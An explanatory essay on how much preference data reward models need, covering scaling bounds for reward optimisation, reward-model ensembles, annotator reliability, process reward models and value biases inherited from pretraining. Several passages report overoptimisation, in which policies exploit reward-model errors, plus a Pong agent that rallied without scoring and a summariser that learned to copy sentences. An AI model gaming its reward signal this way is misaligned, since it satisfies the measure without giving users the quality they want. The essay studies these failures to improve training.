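*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the formula for data that was missing in 2022. It examines how far a policy should move from its starting point when the reward model was trained on M comparisons.

They analyse a simplified world with a fixed stock of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p, and the policy must pick a suitable one. Someone compares M pairs of answers without knowing in advance which prompt will come or which answers are good. The starting policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so it gets the average. The question is how far above average a policy that has seen the comparisons can get if its KL divergence from the starting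 policy is at most K. The answer is

```
gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
```

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. The first depends on how far the policy may move, and the second on how much it can learn from the comparisons.

#### The proof

The limit on movement starts from the answers that the starting policy picks. Their rewards follow a normal distribution, so for any positive number t, the average of e^(t × reward above the mean) is at most e^(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality says that the average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^(that quantity) under the old one. Applying it to t times the reward above the mean gives

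```
t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2,    so    gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2
```

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So a policy that stays close to its starting point can't gain much, no matter how good its information is.

The limit on information starts by counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so choosing one of those earns the average reward. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best of them, or fall back on an average answer if all were below average. Let Z be the reward above the mean that this ideal choice earns. Since e^(tZ) is never larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t × reward above the mean) over the suitable compared answers,

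```
average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2)
```

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives an average Z of at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The logarithm appears because the largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

#### What the bound implies

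Suppose p is 0.01 and the policy may move as far as it likes. The third column below gives the KL divergence at which the two limits meet, and the last column the number of answers that best-of-N needs to reach it:

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | KL divergence where the limits meet | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 3.0 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 | 540 |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 | 5,400 |
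| 1 million | 4.5σ | 9.9 | 54,000 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the bound by just over half. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM). Slower growth forgoes some of the possible gain, and faster growth risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, this means that N can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The bound doesn't capture overoptimisation, though. In the simplified world, a policy that uses the comparisons perfectly stops improving at the limit but doesn't get worse. In practice, gold scores fall because real reward models are overconfident in wrong scores, and the theorem doesn't give the rate of that decline.

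It also does not guarantee that anyone can reach the limit. To show what is achievable, the paper compares every pair within a small set of answers. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, this ranks about 447 answers, of which four or five suit a given prompt. The paper proves that the achievable gain comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound as the numbers grow very large. At these values, however, the formula for the achievable gain gives about 1.7σ, less than half the upper bound.

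#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of the curve with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they tried many values of N and recorded the highest gold score that each reward model reached. They also reweighted the answers by e raised to a multiple of the learned score, which approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

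Across ten combinations of model size, label noise and selection method, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak gain. Curves based on M or √M fitted far worse, but one based on log M fitted about as well. For the smallest reward model, the log M curve explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels and 95.4% with noisy labels, compared with 99.2% and 95.1% for the √(log M) curve. Statistical tests found no clear difference between the two in either case.

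The two curves have almost the same shape over this range but separate beyond it. If data grew another hundredfold, to 30 million comparisons, the additional gain would be about 59% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons under the square-root law, and about 74% under the plain logarithm. Both predict strongly diminishing returns, and that conclusion is firmer than either percentage.

The experiment's design limits how literally one can use the formula. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so 600 comparisons came from only two prompts and 300,000 from a thousand. A reward model should learn more per comparison from a dataset with one pair per prompt, and its curve could start much higher.

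The theory also assumes that a comparison provides no information about answers outside the pair. Taken literally, it predicts no gain in the experiment, where every test answer was new. Real reward models generalise to new answers through shared features, and the probability p has to stand in for that. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, so a developer can use the table above to see how the limit grows, but not to choose K.

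Finally, the experiment only reweighted or selected existing answers, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, since many changes to a policy have nothing to do with reward. Policies in the summarisation work reached divergences of 19, far above any value in the table. A developer using reinforcement learning therefore has to find the peak by testing.

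About three of the ten reward models on each curve were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer, yet a smooth curve still fitted all ten closely. This suggests that the floor near 2,000 comparisons was specific to the older models or to the OpenAI set-up.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold reward model judges the same comparison the same way every time. Even when researchers add noise to its labels, as Aouad and colleagues did by changing 33.6% of them, the errors are random and average out over many comparisons. The gold model has no individual annotators, so these experiments can't measure what happens when a reward model learns five people's quirks. Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

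One can extend the simplified world to get a rough idea of the effect. Suppose each annotator's score for an answer is its quality plus a steady personal taste, that tastes are independent across annotators, and that they vary from answer to answer as much as quality does. This is a deliberately strong assumption. Even a perfect learner then learns quality plus the pool's average taste, and selection spends part of its effort on the taste:

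| Annotators | Share of the possible gain that users get | 100,000 comparisons support as much as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 2,200 without quirks |
| 5 | 91% | 28,000 without quirks |
| 40 | 99% | 83,000 without quirks |

The last column again uses p = 0.01. The limit grows slowly with M, so losing even 9% of the gain is equivalent to losing most of the comparisons. More labels from the same people raise the limit but do not change the share in the middle column.

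The table covers only the mild kind of failure, in which users get less than they could. If the taste is for something a policy can add without limit, such as warnings, more optimisation can make the answers worse.

### What a change of seed reveals

Training several reward models on the same comparisons with different seeds takes little extra compute, because they all start from one pretrained model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five and compared three ways of combining their scores. The simplest takes the mean. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean.

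Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and all give another answer 1.3. Averaging the scores ranks the first answer higher, 1.4 to 1.3, because of a single high score. Worst-case scoring, which uses the lowest score, ranks the second higher, 1.3 to 0.8. Uncertainty-weighted scoring also ranks the second higher if it subtracts 0.5 times the variance from the mean, because the first answer's variance of 0.66 lowers its score to 1.07.

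Coste and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao's with open models and randomly flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs. When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of reward models raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Scoring answers by the ensemble's worst case or with a penalty for uncertainty did not lead to overoptimisation, but using the ensemble's mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to these methods prevented it without visibly lowering the gold score, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The gains from ensembles added to those from more comparisons.

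Disagreement between the reward models was also a warning sign. As a policy trained against the mean score of reward models trained on noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew to about two and a half times its starting value. With a penalty on variance, it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards answers whose scores the comparison data did not determine, so reward models trained from different seeds scored them differently.

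Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence, because they may share an error. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles keep their members' shared bias towards length and lists. It also tested the effect of the pretraining seed. When one reward model selected the best answers, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also scored them highly, but models from a different pretraining run scored them significantly lower. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates how uncertain the scores are.

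Quirks are even harder to detect this way because all the members of such an ensemble train on the same labels. If one annotator supplied most of the comparisons about medical advice, every member learns her taste and their scores agree. A developer could instead train each member on a different group of annotators. The members' scores would then diverge where the groups' tastes differ, and worst-case scoring would favour answers that suit every group.

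This would reduce accuracy somewhat. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because members trained on less did worse. In the simplified world, with p at 0.01, cutting each member's share from 100,000 comparisons to 20,000 lowers the limit on its gain from 3.9σ to 3.5σ. That loss may be acceptable when a few people supplied most of the labels, but a bias that all the groups share would still go undetected.

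## How data needs grow with the difficulty of the task

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) used 700 human comparisons per task to teach simulated robots to hop and run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used 60,000 human labels to train a summariser, which mostly learned to copy sentences. Summarising is clearly harder, but a task can be hard in at least four ways: the judgment may depend on many features of an answer, the prompts may vary widely, people may struggle to tell which answer is better, and the cases that matter most may be rare.

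### How many features the judgment depends on

The effect of the number of features is easiest to see when developers train only the last layer of a reward model, so that training has to find just one weight for each of d known features. For this case, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that after n comparisons

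```
typical error in a score gap ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )
```

Here C is a constant, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and the typical error is the root-mean-square error over the pairs in the dataset. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many comparisons, and halving the error requires four times as many.

For closely matched answers, the earlier figure of a quarter of a unit of information per label implies a typical error of about 2√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. An error of 0.2 would turn an even choice into a 55% preference. Keeping the error to that level takes 100 comparisons per feature, which is 1,000 comparisons for 10 features, 10,000 for 100 features, and about 205,000 for the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state of Llama-3.2-1B. Developers train useful reward models on far fewer. One reason may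 be that, as Zhu and colleagues note, the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually fill only a small part of the possible space.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They assume the features are fixed, but developers usually also train the layers that produce them.

At the other extreme, a scoring method may use no shared features and rate every item separately, as chess ratings do with players. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) found in simulations and on real data that the number of random comparisons such a method needs to reach a given accuracy grows like N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 1,000 items to 10,000 takes about 13 times as many comparisons. A reward model can't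 work this way, because nearly every answer it scores is new.

### Data about the answers a policy will choose

The bound on the score gap applies to pairs like those in the dataset, but a policy may favour answers that the dataset hardly covers. The bound for a policy therefore includes a coverage term, which is large when the best answers depend on features that rarely differ between the compared answers. If a feature differs in a share q of the pairs, its coverage term is 1/√q. For a feature that differs in one pair in a hundred, the error is ten times as large as for one that differs in every pair, and offsetting it takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

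Christiano and colleagues found that poor coverage harmed training. When they collected labels only at the start, the labels covered only part of the goal, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Collecting new labels throughout training worked much better.

Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers in which a policy that always picks the highest fitted score stays, on average, at least 0.1 below the best answer, however many comparisons are collected. Their remedy gives each answer the lowest score that is still plausible given the data, similar to the worst-case scoring of ensembles. In the same example, the shortfall of a policy that uses these scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons, n, grows.

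The method doesn't transfer directly to neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty has a similar effect.

### How varied the prompts are

More varied prompts require more comparisons only if what the reward model learns from one kind of prompt doesn't carry over to another. The same labels work for recipes and legal advice if accuracy and clarity carry the same weights in both, but if each of ten kinds of prompt needs its own weights, the reward model needs ten times as many labels. Similarly, in the simplified setting of Aouad and colleagues, the limit on the policy's gain depends on the number of comparisons multiplied by p, the overlap between prompts, so keeping the same limit with a tenth of the overlap requires ten times as many comparisons.

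The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues also fits the earlier evidence that extra prompts improve a reward model more than extra answers to the same prompts. When a developer splits rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the error bound shrinks with the number of prompts, not the much larger number of pairs.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proposes a measure called connectivity for how well one dataset prepares a reward model for another. For any two scoring rules the model could learn, their disagreement on the training pairs is divided by their disagreement on the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is near zero, two rules can agree on every training pair and still rank the test answers differently.

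The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, keeping the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed. They tested all of them on UltraFeedback pairs that a Skywork reward model had relabelled:

| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue (HH-RLHF) | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
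| SHP (Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight points across datasets with the same number of labels. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low scores of the first two datasets to their emphasis on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general requests. This explanation is plausible, but four datasets are a small test of the measure. The Anthropic data have slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having nearly four times the connectivity. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because it was tested on pairs from its own source.

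### How reliably people can judge

A label carries less information when the annotator is less likely to be right. Suppose that either answer is equally likely to be the better one and that the annotator identifies it with probability p. Information theory then gives the content of the label in bits:

```
information = 1 + p × log2(p) + (1 - p) × log2(1 - p)
```

A label that is always right carries one bit, and a coin toss carries none:

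| Annotator is right | Information per label | Labels that match 1,000 at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1,000 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 1,900 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 4,500 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 18,000 |

A drop in reliability from 90% to 60% therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by about 18. The factor was 16 in the earlier calculation for random errors, which measured how much information a label gives about one feature's weight.

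The reliability of annotators' labels also depends on how close the answers are. In the model by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, people can't reliably compare two items whose perceived strengths differ by less than a cutoff. Even with a careful annotator, a close pair is harder to learn, because the reward model ranks it correctly only if its error is smaller than the true gap. If the gap is half as large, the error must be too, which takes about four times as many comparisons.

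Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of the gap between items' scores on synthetic data, using 16 items whose true scores came from a small neural network. When they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order, reward models trained on few comparisons ranked the items much more accurately, but the advantage shrank with more comparisons. When they shrank all the gaps in another experiment, choosing pairs with better connectivity no longer helped, because the gaps were too small for the model to learn the order.

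Developers can widen the gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers by using the best of N sampled answers as the preferred one. The dataset then has fewer comparisons between middling answers, a drawback that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines.

All these calculations assume that annotators' mistakes are random. If the wrong answer looks more convincing in some kind of pair, and annotators are therefore right only 30% of the time, each label carries as much information as one that is right 70% of the time, but the reward model learns the wrong rule from it.

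### How rare the decisive cases are

Suppose one prompt in a thousand describes chest pain, and the quality of an answer to it depends on features that don't matter for other prompts. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons then contains only about 100 from which the reward model can learn to score such answers.

For closely matched answers, the earlier results combine into a rough formula for the number of comparisons n:

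```
n ≈ 4d / ( q × (1 - 2e)² × ε² )
```

Here d is the number of features whose weights the model has to learn, q is the share of pairs that provide evidence about them, e is the share of labels flipped at random, and ε is the acceptable error in a score gap. Variety enters through q, because with ten equally common kinds of prompt and separate weights for each, only a tenth of the pairs help with any one kind. With ε at 0.2, the formula gives:

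| Task | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| 10 features, one kind of prompt, 10% random errors | 1,600 |
| The same with 100 features | 16,000 |
| The same as the first, with ten kinds of prompt | 16,000 |
| The same as the first, with 40% random errors | 25,000 |
| The same as the first, with evidence in 1% of pairs | 160,000 |
| All four difficulties together | 250 million |

The factors multiply, so a task that is moderately difficult in several ways can need an impractical number of labels. The last row is pessimistic because it assumes that what the model learns from one kind of prompt doesn't help with another, and that the developer samples pairs at random. But it shows why one task can need thousands of times as many labels as another without seeming thousands of times harder.

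### From simulated robots to summaries

The projects that introduced preference learning for neural networks give a historical comparison:

| Task | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| A backflip by a simulated robot | 900 | Consistent backflips |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Good on some games, poor on others |
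| Continuing a story in a given style | 5,000 | As good as with 20,000 |
| Summarising posts and articles | 60,000 | Mostly copied sentences |

The labels in the last two rows each picked the best of four texts, so they contain more information than a choice between two.

The robotics tasks were easy in nearly every respect. Their true rewards were simple functions of positions and speeds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips of one or two seconds each. Atari games have more varied situations. When Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents on synthetic labels, which always matched the true reward, the agents still needed about 3,300 labels to come close to the results of ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. Annotators' mistakes therefore can't explain why Atari took more labels than robotics, though the two sets of experiments also used different training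 algorithms, which may be part of the reason.

Mistakes do seem to have increased the number of labels needed. On most of the games, human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as a synthetic set 40% smaller. If random errors were the only cause of a 40% loss, about 11% of the labels would have been wrong. The researchers also suspect that contractors were inconsistent with each other and that uneven labelling concentrated the labels on a few situations.

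For its style tasks, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue book excerpts in a happy or vividly descriptive way. People preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 labels to those of the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description, and more labels didn't help.

Annotator reliability can't explain why style took fewer labels than summaries, because the agreement rate given earlier for this project was lower for happiness (38%) than for summaries of Reddit posts (46%). Style probably took fewer labels because it depends on fewer features and because a pretrained language model already represents sentiment well.

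The figure of 5,000 also depends on how one measures success. In a separate test, the researchers used a smaller version of GPT-2 and replaced the annotators with an automatic sentiment classifier, whose labels contained no mistakes. A policy trained from these labels still needed 20,000 to 60,000 of them to score nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. People comparing short texts may not notice improvements that a classifier can measure.

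None of these experiments varied difficulty alone on a real task. The projects differ in their models, training methods, types of label and standards of success. A controlled study would keep the base model and annotators fixed and change one thing, such as the number of subjects the prompts cover, while keeping the number of comparisons per subject the same. Pukdee and colleagues varied score gaps in a similar way, but only with synthetic data.

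### A summariser that learned to copy

The summarisation result shows what can happen when annotators replace a difficult judgment with a simple check. The researchers trained one policy on Reddit posts and another on news articles, and kept collecting labels on each policy's latest summaries during training. The final policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for posts and 98% for articles. They chose which sentences to copy, usually skipping greetings and other opening phrases, but so did the untrained model.

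Annotators preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. But they also preferred the first three sentences of the source, which take no training to produce, to the summaries from policies trained with 60,000 labels. They did so 55% of the time for posts and 60% for articles.

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 copied summaries of posts and 30 of articles, and found that 26 and 29 were accurate. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries produced only 8 and 19 accurate ones, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Annotators who preferred the copies to these paraphrases may have chosen sensibly.

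But accuracy doesn't easily explain why annotators so strongly preferred copied summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers suggest that some annotators mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is much faster than checking its meaning against the source. Labels arrived continuously during training, which made quality control harder, and the researchers didn't notice the habit in time.

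With more labels, the reward model would have predicted this check more precisely. The comparisons between policies don't show a steady benefit from more data either. For posts, annotators preferred the policy with 60,000 labels to the one with 15,000 in 79% of cases, but to the one with 30,000 in only 40%. For articles, they preferred it to the policy with 15,000 labels in 47% of cases and to the one with 30,000 in 62%. These results are noisy, since the researchers mostly compared single training runs.

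OpenAI's next summarisation project used a similar number of comparisons, about 64,000, but put much more work into choosing and training annotators. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. They told new annotators which summary they would have chosen and why, and kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Annotators could then raise hard cases in a shared chat room, in office hours or on video calls. As with InstructGPT, this process brings annotators closer to the researchers' opinions, but it also makes it much easier to notice when annotators use a shortcut such as checking for copying.

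### Judging long work step by step

Long answers are harder to judge reliably because an annotator may not have time to check everything. Suppose two reports each make 20 claims, and one of the 40 claims is false. An annotator who can check only five claims in each report finds the error 25% of the time and otherwise guesses, so she picks the better report 62.5% of the time. Her label then carries about 0.05 bits of information about which report is better. If she could check 18 claims in each, she would be right 95% of the time, and her label would carry 0.71 bits, about 16 times as much. If she chooses the more fluent report instead of guessing when she finds no error, her labels also train the reward model to favour fluency.

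A comparison of two long runs by an agent also shows only which run was better overall, not which actions made it better. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Very short clips were also inefficient, because people spent most of their time working out what was happening.

Labelling each step separately can recover some of the lost information. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. Annotators mark steps as correct until they reach the first error and then stop, because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, it may be unclear what counts as correct after that. If a solution misreads a price in its third step and adds correctly in its fourth, the fourth step is valid but doesn't help solve the problem. A ten-step solution has eleven possible labels, one for each position of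 the first error and one for no error, so its label can carry up to 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for a verdict on the final answer.

Researchers first developed this method extensively for mathematics, where it is expensive to have people label each step. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early project in which experts labelled about 75,000 worked examples step by step. The resulting model scored 57.5% on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first error.

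A common automatic substitute has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and labels the step with the share of attempts that reach the known answer. With eight attempts, a step from which the model succeeds half the time gets a label with a standard error of 0.18, and halving that error takes 32 attempts. The label also measures the step's correctness imperfectly, because a strong model can recover from a mistake and a weak one can fail after a correct step. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these automatic labels can be worse than labels from people or from language models that judge the steps directly, but keeping only labels on which several methods agree makes them more reliable.

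Other methods reduce the work of labeling. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) measures how much a step raises the model's confidence in the right answer relative to a wrong one, and reports using over 80% less time and computation than repeated attempts. Duan and colleagues trained a model with many separate outputs and had a larger language model label only the solutions on which those outputs disagreed or were uncertain. With half the labels from a set of 100,000 solutions, the model did as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of them. A version trained on a much larger collection reached 75.0%. This doesn't show that the machine labels were better than the experts' labels, because the two projects also used different amounts of data.

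*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. A model writes a check of every step in a solution, then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction, but better checks tend to lead to better predictions, so the checks improve too. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to find errors well from 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong.

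Each solution in these experiments has a final answer that a computer or a stronger model can check. A coding agent's work may come with tests that serve the same purpose, but a legal opinion or a treatment plan often has no agreed answer, so an expert has to judge the work itself. If ordinary annotators are right 60% of the time and experts 90%, an expert's label is worth up to about 18 times the price of an ordinary one, provided the ordinary annotators' errors are random.

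## What pretrained knowledge and better-chosen comparisons save

A developer who can't afford more labels can start from a base model that has already learned much of what makes an answer good, or choose more informative pairs to label. Both work, sometimes very well. But when a reward model is trained on fewer labels, the base model's biases have more influence on it, and so does each choice by the few remaining annotators.

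### What a capable base model already knows

A language model can often judge answers without being trained as a reward model. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, which of two answers was better. It agreed with the labels on four benchmarks an average of 81.8% of the time. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B averaged 82.0% after training on 26 million preference pairs.

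The 26 million pairs did have some value. Alibaba had already tuned Qwen3-8B to follow instructions, probably with preference data of its own, and a judge can reason in writing before it decides, while a reward model outputs a single number. Another Skywork model, based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on 40 million pairs, averaged 90.9%. Still, the base model already has much of the ability these benchmarks measure.

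With only 1,000 comparisons, there is little to gain from changing what the base model has learned. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs, used each one to pick the best of 16 answers, and scored the chosen answers with a gold reward model. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the answers scored 1.43 when they trained only a small network on top of Llama-3.1-8B's fixed hidden states, and 1.49 when they trained the whole model. On summaries, the small network did slightly better, 0.78 against 0.69. Yang and colleagues had found fixed hidden states worse than ordinary training in nearly every test, but they used at least 40,000 comparisons.

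One can think of the base model as a stock of labels that the reward model has before training begins. Suppose that moving its weight on some feature takes as much evidence as 100 labels would supply. Then

```
learned weight = (100 × base model's weight + n × weight implied by the labels) / (100 + n)
```

where n counts only labels on pairs that differ in the feature. If the base model's weight is about right, the reward model needs few labels. If it is wrong, half the error remains after 100 relevant labels and a tenth after 900. For a feature that differs in one pair in a thousand, 100 relevant labels take 100,000 comparisons.

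The same formula applies to quirks. With ten relevant labels from one annotator, the reward model picks up only about a tenth of her deviation. When the dataset is small, a reward model built on a strong base model therefore learns little of its annotators' quirks, but it keeps the base model's leanings instead. As the same five people add more labels, their average taste replaces those leanings.

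### Values inherited from pretraining

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of such leanings. The researchers give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", score a long list of words as answers, and rank the words by score. Some of them had earlier scored every token in the models' vocabularies and found that a reward model based on Google's Gemma ranked variations of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama ranked variations of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

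To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' word lists for studying two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. The researchers ranked these words with ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations.

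Both model families give high scores to communion words, so the difference between them is one of degree. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

#### Tracing the difference to the base models

The same split appears in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves give to these words, both after instruction tuning and in the purely pretrained versions. The researchers also used the idea behind DPO, that the difference between two policies implies a reward, and asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain logarithm of the probability ratio gives extreme values to junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

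```
score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q - log p)
```

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. A word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 40% in Llama scores 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35. A word that is a thousand times more likely in Llama than in Gemma scores almost zero if its probability in Llama is only one in a billion. On the question of the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size, so using a larger base model doesn't remove the problem.

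A reward model's last layer starts from random weights, so the leaning has to come through the hidden states. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism open. One guess is that Gemma represents love as closer to other things people praise, so training on labels that favour kind or helpful answers also raises the score of "love".

#### How many labels it takes to close the gap

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base model, so the researchers trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, used identical settings, and made two passes over either about 77,000 Skywork comparisons or subsets of Unified Feedback, another public collection. For comparison they added reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with the text-generation term in the loss:

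| Base models compared | Training comparisons | Gap in values at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 (Unified Feedback) | Clear, smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrower than at the start, still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Mostly gone |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, regularised | 632,000 from mixed sources, then Skywork | Large |

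The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. In the Skywork run, the gap narrowed early and then stayed the same from about a third of the way through training, so a second pass over the same comparisons could not replace new ones. The Qwen model, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, didn't move closer to Llama at all during that run.

The last row suggests a trade-off in Yang and colleagues' regularisation. It helps when the dataset is small because it stops training from distorting what the base model knows, but for the same reason it may also preserve the base model's values. Christian and colleagues raise this possibility but say a targeted experiment is needed to test it.

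These results rest on one-word answers to an unusual question. Preference datasets contain few pairs that bear on whether freedom is greater than love, so one would expect the base model to matter most there. A reward model may well need no more than 13,000 comparisons to learn that an answer about headaches should be accurate. The evidence is also limited to reward scores, without policies trained on them. And when the gap closes, the two models agree with each other, but they may still disagree with the people they serve.

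Even so, the study gives developers a simple check. They can train reward models from two base models on the same comparisons and look for answers that the two rank differently. The labels weren't enough to determine how those answers rank. A test on held-out annotators would miss this problem if few of the test pairs involve the values in question.

### Turning a few comparisons into written criteria

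If the base model can already apply terms like "accurate" and "concise" correctly, a developer may not need to learn weights at all. Several recent methods turn the comparisons into a written list of criteria and have a language model judge new answers by it.

Xie and colleagues do this with 70 preference pairs. A language model reads one pair with its label and writes criteria that would explain the choice. It then judges the pair again using only those criteria, and if its choice doesn't match the label, it revises them, up to ten times. The criteria from each batch of ten pairs go into a common pool, and an algorithm keeps the ones that differ most in meaning. After 70 pairs, new criteria added almost nothing to those already kept, so the process stopped with about 60, which the model grouped under five headings.

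The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the method helped most, and the average over four benchmarks:

| Judge or reward model | Preference pairs used | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain instructions | 0 | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, five labelled pairs in the prompt | 5 | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, general instructions written by researchers | 0 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
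| Qwen3-8B, learned criteria | 70 | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.1-8B | 40 million | 86.5% | 90.9% |

Xie and colleagues describe their judge's win over the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. But the judge nearly matched that model before it saw any of the 70 pairs. Instructions written for another benchmark, Arena-Hard, gave about two thirds of the gain on RewardBench 2 without any pairs. The 70 labels added the remaining two points or so, and the best trained reward model still scores well above the judge. Xie and colleagues say that the criteria multiply a base model's ability but can't replace it. The method also takes more compute to run, because it works best when the judge votes several times on each pair.

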